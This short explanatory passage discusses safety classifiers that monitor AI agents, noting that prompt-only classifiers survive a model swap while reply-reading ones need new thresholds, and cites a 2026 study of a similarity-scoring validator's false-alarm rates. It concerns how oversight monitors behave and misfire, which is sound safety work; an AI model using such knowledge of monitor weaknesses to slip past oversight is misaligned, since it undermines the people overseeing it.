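A separate classifier that reads only prompts can, like SelfOracle, stay in use when the model it protects is replaced. One that reads replies may need a new threshold, because the new model writes differently. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a validator that scores text similarity in the replies of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. With calibrated thresholds, the validator raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models, but it flagged 7.8% of one model's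 legitimate replies to new kinds of request and 35.9% of the other's.
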